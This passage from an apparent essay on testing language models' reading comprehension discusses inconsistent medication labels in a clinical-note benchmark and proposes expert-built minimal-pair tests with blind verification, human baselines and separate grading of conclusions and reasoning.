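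The medication labels were also inconsistent. In one note's list of discharge drugs, annotators marked two antibiotics as needing follow-up but not aspirin or several other drugs, perhaps because short courses need checking and long-term drugs don't. But they also marked a sentence about an antibiotic that doctors had already stopped in hospital. That drug needed no follow-up, so a model lost credit for correctly ignoring the sentence.

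GPT-5.2 fell furthest behind the best older model on medication, with an F1 of 0.405 against 0.668. In the other categories the gap was never more than about 0.12. A model trained on CLIP's labels could have learned their odd conventions, while GPT-5.2 could learn them only from the prompt. That would explain the gap without any difference in comprehension.

Some of the errors were real, though. One note recorded that doctors had started warfarin, a blood thinner, with a target range for a clotting test, which means someone has to keep testing the patient's blood. The models often missed this. Here they were apparently the ones relying on form, since the sentence was in the past tense and contained no instruction. Other mistakes occurred because the researchers gave the models 15 sentences at a time, which sometimes separated a list of drugs from its heading.

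Dalmia and colleagues didn't count the errors of each kind, so nobody can correct the scores for them. They argue that without reasons for the labels, nobody can tell a reasoning failure from a difference in labeling conventions. If the annotators had written "antibiotic course to finish at home" beside one label and "under the instructions heading" beside another, a later researcher could have told the two apart.

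### What the experts should do

Lawyers or clinicians should write the edits, because they know which small changes alter what a document does. An edit should look like something a party might have negotiated or a doctor might have written. Some pairs should start from an ordinary document and make it unusual, and others should start from a real unusual document and make it ordinary. Otherwise a model could learn to give an unusual answer whenever it sees signs of editing.

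Other experts must then confirm that each edit had its intended effect. They should see one version at a time, mixed with unrelated documents, and answer the same question as the model. A reviewer who sees both versions side by side knows that something has changed and may find a difference that an ordinary reader would miss. The testers keep a minimal pair only if the experts' answers change as intended, and an irrelevant edit only if their answers stay the same. Without this check, the answer key may contain errors, and if 10% of the key to a yes-or-no test is wrong, a perfect reader scores 90%.

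These answers also provide the human baseline that the potemkin experiments lacked. The competent reader's 90% score in the example was an assumption, which a real test could replace with experts' measured scores.

Testers could borrow a further check from trademark surveys, which US courts use to find out how consumers understand a brand name. Grimmelmann and colleagues describe how the method gained acceptance. Specialists developed standard procedures and control questions, and opposing parties still challenge each other's surveys down to the wording. Testers could likewise ask a lawyer to argue for the opposite answer to each question and drop any question where the argument is convincing. They should also publish the prompts, the model versions and the number of variations they tried.

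If the answers are longer than a verdict or an amount, someone has to grade them without knowing whether a model or a colleague wrote them. Lawyers in earlier experiments tended to prefer longer answers, so graders should first mark the conclusion against the confirmed answer, then mark the reasoning separately. Testers can mix in fluent answers that contain a known misreading to measure how often graders notice it.

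Experts will still disagree about some passages. The testers should record each expert's answer with the reason for it and report those passages separately. They can still use these passages to check whether a model is consistent. If two readings of a clause are both defensible, a model isn't wrong to choose either one, but it fails the test if it switches to the other after an edit that every expert considers irrelevant.
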